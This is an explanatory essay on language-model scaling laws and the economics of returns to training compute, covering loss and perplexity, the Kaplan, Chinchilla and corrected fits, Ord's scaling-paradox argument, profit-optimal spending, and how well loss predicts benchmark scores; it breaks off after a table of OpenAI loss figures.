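# From loss scaling curves to economic returns: how to read AI scaling for capability and risk planning

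## Loss curves, compute and the economic vocabulary of returns

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the model by running it over a very large body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that do come next. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error after training to the resources used to train it. Developers use these formulas to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. In late 2026, two senior scientists published the error curves of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, and discussed whether developers could use the curves to set safety limits (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity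 and Intelligence*; Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Customers pay for what a model can do, not for lower prediction error itself, and people concerned about misuse care about the harm it could help someone do. Relating prediction error to a model's usefulness or potential for harm takes some economics, chiefly the terms economists use for how an output responds to its inputs. Writers on AI already use several of these terms, especially "diminishing returns", but not always with the same meaning.

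### Loss and perplexity

The usual measure of prediction error is the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the words "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these values over all tokens.

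Suppose a model assigns a probability of 5% to "really" after "I", 20% to "like" after "I really", and 2% to "chocolate" after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91, and their average, the loss, is 2.84. A better model that assigns 4% to "chocolate" and the same probabilities to the other two words has a loss of 2.61. A model that assigned 100% to every correct token would have a loss of zero.

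Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For the first model it is about 17, so the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 17 equally likely tokens. Pachocki treats the two measures as equivalent because each can be calculated from the other, and the "log-perplexity" on OpenAI's charts is the loss. However, the better model above has an 8% lower loss but a 21% lower perplexity, so "a 10% improvement" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

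Loss figures also depend on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so raw comparisons between companies are unreliable. They also describe the model only as it is at the end of pretraining. Kaplan points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code by being rewarded for outputs that score well.

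### Training compute and the power law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). When a standard language model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter per token. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND operations. Chinchilla, a model that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

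If the developer divides the compute well between model size and text, the loss falls roughly as

L(C) = E + K·C^(−κ)

E is a floor on the loss, because many words could follow "I really like" and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The rest of the loss, K·C^(−κ), is reducible, where K is a constant and κ is the compute exponent. In a power law like this, multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion, wherever on the curve one starts. With κ at 0.18, each doubling of compute leaves 88% of the previous reducible loss.

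Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the first systematic fits for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and fitted separate power laws for model size, data and compute. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. Their formulas let the loss fall toward zero, although they said that the trends must level off eventually because language is never fully predictable. They estimated, very roughly, that the formulas contradict each other at around 10^12 parameters, where the loss predicted from compute drops below what the formula for data allows.

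Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and put size and data into one formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A/N^α is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss that comes from limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The 2020 fits implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that the two should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2-fold each, and attributed the difference partly to the fixed training schedule and small models in the earlier work. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had the same compute budget as Gopher, an older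 DeepMind model, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

The advice to increase parameters and training tokens equally held up better than the fitted values behind it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again, with A = 482.01, B = 2085.43 and the other values in the table below. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported rounded exponents, and their fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit because they averaged the errors when they should have summed them. The early stop also produced a confidence interval so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, where the original formula implied about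 70. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise and found an interval more than forty times wider than the published one, but it still supported equal growth.

| Fit | Floor E | Size exponent α | Data exponent β | Compute exponent κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
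| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.18 |

The 2020 exponents look far smaller than the later ones partly because they apply to the whole loss, including the floor, while the later ones apply only to the part above it.

The last two values of κ follow from the exponents beside them. Fix the compute, so that a larger model means less text. Making the model 1% larger then shrinks the size term by α percent and, because the text shrinks by about 1%, raises the data term by β percent. At the best division of the budget the gain and the loss cancel:

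α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

The two terms therefore keep a fixed ratio to each other as compute grows. Combining that condition with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Substituting these back into the formula makes both terms fall as C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α+β). *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives the same form. κ is always smaller than either α or β because added compute has to increase both model size and the amount of training text. Small differences in κ change the compute needed a good deal. Halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute on the original Hoffmann fit and about 49 times on the corrected one.

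### Straight lines and flat curves

Scaling charts usually have logarithmic scales on both axes, so that each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. On such axes a power law is a straight line, provided one first subtracts the floor, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out:

log(L − E) = log K − κ·log C

A line that slopes steadily down the page looks like steady progress. On ordinary axes the same curve drops steeply at the far left and then runs almost level. The corrected Hoffmann fit gives these values when the developer divides the compute in the best way:

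| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.49 | 2.31 | 10.0 |
| 10^23 | 0.21 | 2.03 | 7.6 |
| 10^25 | 0.09 | 1.91 | 6.8 |
| 10^27 | 0.04 | 1.86 | 6.4 |

Each row has a hundred times the compute of the row above. The first such step takes 0.27 off the loss and the last takes off 0.05. (The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the runs behind the fit.)

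Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes the same point about the charts of 2020. On the compute chart, reducing the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times the compute, because an exponent of 0.050 means that halving the loss takes 2 to the power 1/0.050, or twenty doublings. The axes are scaled so that the line runs from corner to corner whatever the data, so readers can judge the rate of improvement only from the numbers along the axes. Ord also argues that scaling is an inefficient way to improve AI, which is a larger claim than the chart alone can support.

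### How far to trust a fitted curve

Scaling laws are less general than the word "law" implies. Zhao describes them as empirical regularities within a family of comparable experiments. They hold while the model design, the mix of text, the training method and the test stay much the same, and they can fail when something new becomes scarce, such as good text. Even in their own experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line of best results bent slightly as models grew, so projections from the smallest models differed from projections from the largest.

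A fit can also mislead when nothing has changed. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from the literature, fitted the five-parameter Hoffmann formula in the standard way, and then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, where equally good fits differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute they implied for the same loss. Part of the spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold. An estimate of the compute needed to reach a given loss could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more if it comes from a single curve, even when the data are good.

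### Production functions and returns

In economics, a production function is a formula that gives output from the quantities of the inputs. For example, a bakery with b bakers and v ovens might make 100·√(b·v) loaves a day, so four bakers and four ovens would make 400.

The marginal return to bakers is the extra output from one more baker with the ovens unchanged. The fifth baker adds 47 loaves and the sixth adds 43. The average return is total output divided by the number of bakers, which is 100 loaves with four bakers, 89 with five and 82 with six. An owner who used the average to judge the next hire would expect about twice as many extra loaves as that hire would add.

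Elasticity is the percentage change in output for a 1% change in an input. Here 1% more bakers means about 0.5% more loaves, however many bakers there are. The exponent in a power law is an elasticity, so κ is the percentage by which the reducible loss falls when compute rises by 1%. The elasticity of the total loss is smaller and keeps shrinking as compute grows. At 10^23 FLOP in the table above, 1% more compute lowers the reducible loss by 0.18% but the total loss by only 0.02%.

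Returns to scale describe how output changes when every input grows by the same factor. If four bakers with four ovens make 400 loaves and eight bakers with eight ovens make 800, the bakery has constant returns to scale. Returns to scale would be decreasing if doubling every input less than doubled output, and increasing if it more than doubled output.

In writing on AI, "diminishing returns" may mean that each extra unit of an input adds less than the one before, as with the bakers who have to share ovens. Kaplan and colleagues use the phrase in this sense when they say that returns diminish if a developer increases either model size or data while keeping the other fixed. In the Hoffmann formula, repeatedly enlarging the model on the same text lowers the loss towards E + B/D^β, so it never reaches E. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on language models, likewise describes returns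 as diminishing because each doubling of size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. Compute as a whole also has diminishing returns, since for any positive κ each extra FLOP reduces the loss by less than the one before.

The claim that each improvement costs more than the last is a separate one. With its ovens fixed, the bakery needs 2.25 more bakers to go from 400 loaves to 500 and 2.75 more to go from 500 to 600. If it can also buy ovens, and prices stay steady, every further hundred loaves costs the same. For language models, Lu gives the compute needed to reach a loss L as proportional to (L − E)^(−1/κ), which rises quickly as L approaches the floor E. On the corrected Hoffmann fit, a developer at 10^21 FLOP needs 3.6 times the compute to reduce the loss by 0.1. The next three reductions of 0.1 multiply the compute by a further 5.3, 11 and 70. The cost in money depends on the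 price of each operation as well as the number of operations, and Lu's main argument is that hardware and software must keep making operations cheaper if scaling is to continue.

Neither statement implies that doubling every input less than doubles the output. The bakery example already shows this. If its output were instead proportional to b^0.6·v^0.6, doubling both inputs would produce 2.3 times as many loaves, although each added baker would still contribute less than the one before. With language models, it is unclear what to double, since twice the parameters and twice the text take four times the compute. Zhao calls the exponent of the loss curve a "return-to-scale exponent", but it is not one in the economist's sense until the output is defined. Loss is an error that falls towards a floor, and halving it does not correspond to doubling any particular output. Forethought's essay uses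 the reciprocal of the loss as its measure of accuracy. Using the reciprocal of the perplexity, or of the reducible loss, would give a different figure for returns to scale from the same training runs.

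## Why a power law in loss does not settle the returns

Toby Ord's January 2025 essay for Forethought treats scaling laws as evidence that scaling works badly, although AI companies usually present them as good news. Ord accepts that language models improved quickly, but objects that each improvement took many times more resources than the one before.

### The scaling paradox

By Ord's figures, OpenAI used about 70 times as much training compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. Each model was noticeably better than the last, but anyone who put 70 times the resources into something else would hope for at least that much improvement. Ord sees the same pattern in OpenAI's chart for o1, a 2024 model that reasons through a problem before it answers. Its score on a mathematics contest for strong high-school students rises in a straight line against the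 logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in score multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. Computer scientists usually take this kind of exponential growth as a sign that a method resembles trying every possible answer in turn.

The essay then turns to the loss curves of 2020, with their compute exponent of 0.050. Ord's accuracy measure, a = 1/L, turns the fitted formula into

C = k·a^20

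Doubling a, which means halving the loss, takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. By the same conversion, data must grow as roughly the 11th power of a and parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists normally consider a problem manageable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power, but the powers they meet in practice are rarely above 3. On Ord's account, better training methods make little difference to this scaling because they lower k but leave the power at 20. He cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that such methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year.

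Ord thinks the later Chinchilla experiments show worse returns to compute than those of 2020. The Chinchilla loss curve bends on logarithmic axes, so the compute needed rises faster than any fixed power of accuracy. The results do look worse if one counts the whole loss, but a floor that training cannot remove produces exactly this bend. Halving the loss above the floor takes only about 49 times the compute on the corrected Hoffmann fit, so by that measure the Chinchilla results look far better than those of 2020.

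Ord does not conclude from this that scaling is a bad investment. He writes that when the scaling laws first appeared, developers could still build and fund training runs thousands of times larger, and the result might be a system able to replace more than half of all human labour. He also allows that financial returns may rise very quickly with technical quality. If they rose more than proportionally with resources, marginal returns would increase, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Ord discusses this possibility in only a few sentences, but the economic question depends on it.

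### Returns that diminished from the start

Two months before Ord's essay appeared, the writer Gwern Branwen answered a similar worry on the economics site Econlib. The economist Scott Sumner had compared a language model to a person who reads ten good economics textbooks and then a hundred more. That person, he argued, would surely not end up knowing ten times as much economics. Branwen agreed that returns to data diminish, but replied that developers had always known this, had measured how fast the returns diminish, and had used those measurements to design their models. He saw the same pattern in computing generally, since engineers sent people to the moon with less computing than a web browser now uses for an animated icon, yet computers matter far more today.

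In a one-line note, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Branwen suggests that people should use the phrase to mean results worse than the known power laws predict. By that definition, a model that needs 100 times the compute for a modest drop in loss may not show diminishing returns, because it may be exactly on the curve. If its loss is higher than the curve predicts, something has gone wrong.

When Sumner wrote, the press was reporting that new models at three leading companies had disappointed. Branwen pointed out that outsiders could not tell how the models had fallen short. They might have predicted text less well than expected, predicted text well but done no better on tests, or done better on tests but struck users as no more useful. A loss curve would reveal only the first of these problems.

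Ord has since made the claim more specific. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he said he was neutral on whether the official scaling laws would continue to hold. For practically useful capabilities, he expected the boost that compute had given AI progress since 2020 to weaken by about half, with appreciable slowing from 2027, though he allowed that new ways of using compute might take over from the old ones. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to his essays, raised the possibility that a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Poor returns on a technical scale would then matter little to the buyer, though the reply leaves open whether such cases are common.

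### The choice of unit

Ord's formula has a power of 20 because he uses the reciprocal of the loss. The table below compares that measure with three others that also rise as the loss falls, for the same models on the corrected Hoffmann fit. The index is an invented capability score that rises ten points each time the reducible loss falls by 56%. The last column is the sixth power of the column before it, rescaled to start at 1.

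| Training compute (FLOP) | 1 / loss | Index | 1 / reducible loss | Sixth power of 1 / reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.43 | 100 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 0.49 | 110 | 4.7 | 138 |
| 10^25 | 0.52 | 120 | 10.6 | 19,000 |
| 10^27 | 0.54 | 130 | 24 | 2.6 million |

All four columns rank the models in the same order, but the gains from row to row differ. They shrink in the first column, stay equal in the index, and grow in the last two columns. Compute rises a hundredfold per row and the sixth power rises by more than that, so a developer who cared about that quantity would have increasing returns.

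Ord's distinction between exponential and polynomial growth in compute also depends on the unit used to measure progress. Compute is an exponential function of the index, since each ten-point gain takes 100 times as much compute. It is also a power function of the reciprocal of the reducible loss, with an exponent of about 5.6. Both relations describe the same runs, but a computer scientist could call the first intractable and the second tractable but compute-intensive.

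Some published claims of diminishing returns result from the choice of unit. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, against compute. The fitted curve flattens towards 95%, and near the top each tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so some flattening was certain however much the models improved. A five-point gain from 90% to 95% halves the number of wrong answers, which may be what a customer notices.

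*How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (Bilmes, Bhatt and Das, 2026) shows how diminishing returns can follow from a definition alone. The paper defines the value of a dataset as a constant minus the loss of a model trained on it, then proves that the usual scaling laws make this value submodular, meaning that each addition contributes less the more data there already is. The proof is correct, and the definition is convenient for choosing training data. But the definition assumes that equal drops in loss are worth the same, so it gives no information about what anyone would pay for the resulting model.

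*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) proves that the best division of compute between model size and text stays the same when the loss is replaced with any steadily increasing function of it. Such a change of unit multiplies the benefits of a larger model and of more text by the same factor, which cancels. A developer can therefore divide a training budget well without knowing what lower loss is worth. But to decide how large the budget should be, the developer has to measure output in something people care about, such as revenue, hours of work saved, or harm done.

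### When value outgrows compute

Suppose that the value of a model depends on its reducible loss alone. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives this some support: among models trained on the same mix of text, those with equal loss had similar abilities, whatever their size or design. The curve linking loss to ability varied widely from task to task, though, and on some tasks ability did not even improve steadily as the loss fell. A simple assumption is that value is also a power law:

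R = K·C^(−κ)

V = v·R^(−m)

R is the reducible loss, and v is a constant that sets the units, for example dollars. The exponent m is an elasticity: if the reducible loss falls by 1%, value rises by about m percent. Putting the first formula into the second gives

V = v·K^(−m)·C^(κm)

so value is a power law in compute with exponent κm. The marginal return is the slope of this curve:

dV/dC = κm·v·K^(−m)·C^(κm−1)

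If κm is below 1, each extra FLOP adds less value than the one before. At κm = 1 the marginal return is constant, and above 1 it increases. The loss curve gives κ but not m, which depends on what people do with the model.

The break-even point is m = 1/κ, where halving the loss multiplies value and the required compute by the same factor.

| Compute exponent κ | m needed for constant returns | Rise in value needed when the loss halves |
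|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (2020 fit, whole loss) | 20 | about 1,000,000-fold |
| 0.15 (original Hoffmann fit, reducible loss) | 6.7 | about 100-fold |
| 0.18 (corrected Hoffmann fit, reducible loss) | 5.6 | about 50-fold |

(The second row uses the rounded exponent, which is why its last figure is higher than the 88-fold given earlier.)

The first row is not comparable with the others because the 2020 formula has no floor, so its m measures how value responds to the whole loss. On the corrected Hoffmann fit, the whole loss cannot halve from 2.03 because the floor is 1.82. Small percentage falls are still possible, but they become harder to get as compute grows. On that fit, constant returns require value to rise by about 27% for each 1% fall in the whole loss at 10^21 FLOP, 53% at 10^23 and 114% at 10^25. The first row's figure of 20 is therefore too low for present models if we measure the whole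 loss. The required m for the reducible loss stays at 5.6 throughout.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) builds a fuller model of the same choice. A company with no competitors decides how large a model to train, how much text to train it on and how much of its output to sell. Each customer will pay only if the model's quality passes that customer's own minimum, and a parameter γ describes how these minimums are spread. The price customers will pay rises in proportion to quality at γ = −1, but only with the logarithm of quality at γ = 0. With the exponents Hao and Merrill use, quality grows as C^0.15, where C is compute. A better model lets the company both charge more and sell more, so its revenue, before the cost of running the model, rises as the square of the price. In the most favourable case they allow, γ = −1, revenue therefore grows as C^0.30, well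 short of the exponent of 1 that would give constant returns. To exceed 1, price would have to rise faster than the 3.3rd power of quality. Hao and Merrill assume diminishing returns, as economists usually do, and so exclude anything steeper than proportional growth. They add that someone who expects improvements in AI models to change far more than improvements in other technologies might allow steeper growth.

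They then compare the model with actual growth in training compute, which has been about fivefold a year. They find this too fast to be profitable at γ = 0, where their upper limit is 4.1-fold. Fivefold growth would fit γ of about −0.77, with price rising almost in proportion to quality. But the limit applies to dollars, while the fivefold figure counts operations. A dollar buys about 1.37 times as many operations each year, so fivefold growth in operations is about 3.6-fold growth in dollars, which is within the limit even at γ = 0. Recent spending therefore fits a wide range of assumptions about demand.

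OpenAI has published figures that seem to give κm directly. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by the company's chief financial officer, reports that its computing capacity, stated as the electrical power it draws, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to over $20 billion in the same years. Both roughly tripled each year, so the exponent linking them is almost exactly 1. Friar wrote that more compute would have brought faster growth in customers and revenue.

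In Tremlett and Ord's forum thread, Ben West cited these figures and asked Ord what evidence there was on how a model's value changes with its capabilities. Ord accepted the figures but rejected the implication that compute drove revenue. He argued that revenue depends on competition, prices, the supply of new customers and how much compute goes to training, so it would be a strange coincidence if the exponent stayed at 1 while all of these changed. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, and doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

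The figures are also hard to use for estimating m because capacity in gigawatts includes any machines that answer customers' questions. If a company serves twice as many customers with the same model, it needs about twice as many of those machines and collects about twice the revenue, with no change in loss. An exponent near 1 could come largely from this effect. Estimating m would require revenue figures for two models with different losses, sold at the same time to the same customers.

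### When value levels off

If value follows a power law, R^(−m), it grows without bound as the reducible loss R approaches zero, but real demand may have a limit. For example, a transcription tool is worth little more at 99.99% accuracy than at 99.9% to someone taking meeting notes.

If value has a ceiling, returns must eventually diminish, however steep the curve is at first. Constant or increasing marginal returns would add at least the same amount of value with every further unit of compute, and enough units would carry the total past any ceiling. A curve that rises steeply and then levels off illustrates this:

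V = V_max·C² / (C² + C_0²)

While C is far below C_0, value grows as the square of compute, as if κm were 2. If the ceiling on value is $100 million and C_0 is 10 units of compute, marginal returns increase up to 5.8 units, where the model is worth $25 million, and diminish after that.

Near the floor the loss curve can settle the matter after all. Suppose that a model with no reducible loss would be worth a finite amount V_E, and that small departures from the floor reduce its worth in proportion. Then

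V_E − V ≈ s·R = s·K·C^(−κ)

where s is the value lost per unit of reducible loss. The shortfall in value follows the same power law as the loss, with the same small exponent, and each hundredfold increase in compute removes 56% of it on the corrected Hoffmann fit.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an argument of this kind to conclude that diminishing returns will make the capabilities of AI models converge, so that even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will end up with little advantage. The gap in loss does shrink. A developer with 100 times a rival's compute has a loss 0.27 lower when the rival is at 10^21 FLOP, 0.12 lower at 10^23 and 0.05 lower at 10^25. But the rival's reducible loss is 2.3 times the leader's at every point. If customers pay according to the difference in loss, the leader's advantage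 disappears. If value follows the power law with m = 3, the leader's model is still worth about 12 times as much as the rival's.

Two models with nearly the same average loss can also differ greatly in what they can do. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard calculation, and a better model raises the probability it gives to the right answer from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by less than 0.0005. Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons to think that differences in loss do capture the important differences in capability. Their conclusion about convergence depends on this remaining true for the last few hundredths of the loss, where rare and difficult tokens may account for much of the remaining loss.

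### How much to spend

Even where returns diminish steeply, it may pay to spend a great deal. Write the value of a model as V = a·C^θ, where θ stands for κm and a collects the constants, and let p be the price of a unit of compute. The developer's profit is

a·C^θ − p·C

With θ below 1, profit is highest where one more unit of compute adds exactly as much value as it costs:

aθ·C^(θ−1) = p

C* = (aθ/p)^(1/(1−θ))

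Suppose θ is 0.5, a is 20 and each unit of compute costs $1 million, with value also in millions of dollars. The developer's best purchase is 100 units, even though each unit after the first adds less value than the one before it. The resulting model is worth $200 million, which leaves a profit of $100 million. Stopping at 25 units because returns were diminishing would reduce the profit to $75 million.

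The formula also implies that, at the most profitable level of spending, compute always costs a fraction θ of the model's value. If θ is 0.15, which means severely diminishing returns, compute costs 15% of the value and the remaining 85% is surplus. The average dollar spent on compute has then produced nearly seven dollars of value, although one more dollar would produce only one.

If a new use for the model doubles a, the best purchase of compute more than doubles, because the exponent 1/(1−θ) is greater than 1. At θ = 0.5 it quadruples, from 100 units to 400 in the example. The effect becomes extreme as θ nears 1:

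| θ | Best purchase of compute when a doubles |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.3 times as much |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times |

Halving the price p has the same effect on the quantity bought. The efficiency gains that Lu considers necessary for continued scaling therefore also raise the amount of compute worth buying. The table also shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a developer is overspending. Two people who agree on the loss curve but put θ at 0.8 and 0.9 can arrive at very different budgets.

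At θ = 1 profit is (a − p)·C, so the developer should buy either no compute or as much as it can get. When θ is above 1, the formula for C* gives the point of greatest loss. With θ at 1.5, a at 0.1 and p again at $1 million, the greatest loss is about $15 million at 44 units, while 100 units break even and 400 units earn $400 million. Profit then keeps rising with size, so only something outside the formula can end the spending. Lenders may refuse to lend more, chips or electricity may run short, buyers may bid up the price of compute, or the developer may run out of text. In the Forethought essay, Ord describes a company in this position, which needs either enough money to get through the unprofitable stage or intermediate models that earn enough to pay for the next training run. It can then keep going until it runs short of power, chips or data.

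In Hao and Merrill's model, running out of data can stop a company from scaling up. Once the company has used all its text, it has no reason to make its AI model larger than suits that text. When chips improve, it trains the same AI model for less money, so its spending on training falls.

In the $100 million example, where value rises steeply and then levels off, a developer paying $1 million per unit of compute does best to buy about 24.5 units. The model is then worth 86% of its ceiling, and marginal returns have been diminishing since 5.8 units. With any smooth value curve and a steady compute price, a developer free to choose its budget will normally stop where marginal returns are diminishing, because if they were still increasing, a slightly larger run would earn more. Diminishing returns at the largest current training runs are therefore not evidence that those runs were too large.

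## From loss to capability: what the measurements show

Researchers usually measure what a model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how well a model's loss predicts its benchmark scores.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better, with few scores in between. On short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero. Scores rose sharply only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Loss fell smoothly throughout, with no sign of the jump.

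*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a perfect answer is p^10, which is 3% when p is 70%, 11% at 80%, 35% at 90% and 60% at 95%. If only perfect answers count, a steady gain in p looks like a sudden new ability. More than 92% of the abrupt abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for partly correct sums, its scores improved gradually.

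Partial credit makes forecasting easier, but a customer who needs a correct sum has little use for nine correct digits out of ten. The scoring rule also doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of text and plotted their scores against loss instead of size. Models with equal loss scored about equally, whatever their size and however much text they had processed. On some benchmarks, including a general-knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. The threshold remained when they used smoother scoring rules. The 2.2 figure holds only for their text and their way of splitting it into tokens, so another developer could find its own threshold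 only by training a model that crosses it.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice exams depend partly on the probabilities that a model gives to the wrong options, which the loss does not measure. The tester usually compares the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each option and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. Schaeffer and colleagues showed the effect of the wrong options in 2024 with five families of models and twelve benchmarks.

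Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Training on text in which "Canberra" is the next word raises the probability of "Canberra" and so lowers the loss on that word. The tester then divides the probability of "Canberra" by the total for all four cities, because no other word counts as an answer. Finally, the tester marks the question right if "Canberra" has the largest share and wrong otherwise. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct word, but the last two steps also depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong cities. Three invented models show what can happen:

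| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne and Perth, each | Loss on "Canberra" | Canberra's share of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 2% | 2% | 2.30 | 63% | right |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | 5% | 1.61 | 36% | wrong |
| Large | 40% | 25% | 2% | 0.92 | 58% | right |

The loss falls by the same amount with each increase in model size, but the answer changes from right to wrong and then back to right. The medium model has learned more about Australia than the small one, including that Sydney is often in the news, and this leads it to answer incorrectly.

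Schaeffer and colleagues found that each step from log-probability to graded answer weakened the relation between compute and results on individual questions. Forecasting the scores would require forecasting how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale. Averaging over thousands of questions removes some of the noise if the probabilities of the wrong options vary independently, but it does not help when models of a given size all favor the same kind of plausible wrong answer.

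### How often extrapolation works

Some forecasts have nevertheless been accurate. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024) forecast how Meta's largest Llama 3 model would do on a science exam before training it. They used small training runs to predict the loss on the correct answers from compute. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly, adding Meta's older Llama 2 models to cover the upper part of the curve, which the small runs could not reach. The forecast extended over four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low.

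Results on larger sets of tasks are mixed. Researchers tested a similar two-step method on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, predicting the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. On four benchmarks, the predictions were within two percentage points. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points, which could be as large as the improvement being forecast. Scores on these four also varied a good deal between neighbouring checkpoints (copies of a model saved late in the same training run), so some of the error came from variation in the scores that a better curve would not have removed.

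*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on 46 tasks and found that only 39% improved along a smooth, predictable line as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a line, or had no trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could change which pattern appeared. The 39% is a different measure from the four out of eight in the two-step test, because it counts tasks with a regular trend, while the two-step test counted errors in points. Both figures come from models far smaller than those the leading companies sell.

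Forecasts for leading models often leave out the loss, which developers seldom publish. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares two ways to forecast without it. The direct way predicts a benchmark score from training compute or release date. The indirect way first predicts a general measure of ability from compute or date, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a score on a particular benchmark. The general measure is either a rating based on head-to-head comparisons or the main factor behind a model's scores on many tests. It can include gains from later stages of training, but it can't be measured until a model has been built and tested.

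### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same text, which came from its own code and was held out of training. The main values below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short news summary by overfeed.news, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The final column gives the probability that a model would have to assign to every correct token to produce the same loss.

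| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Level at which groundbreaking results in mathematics began | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
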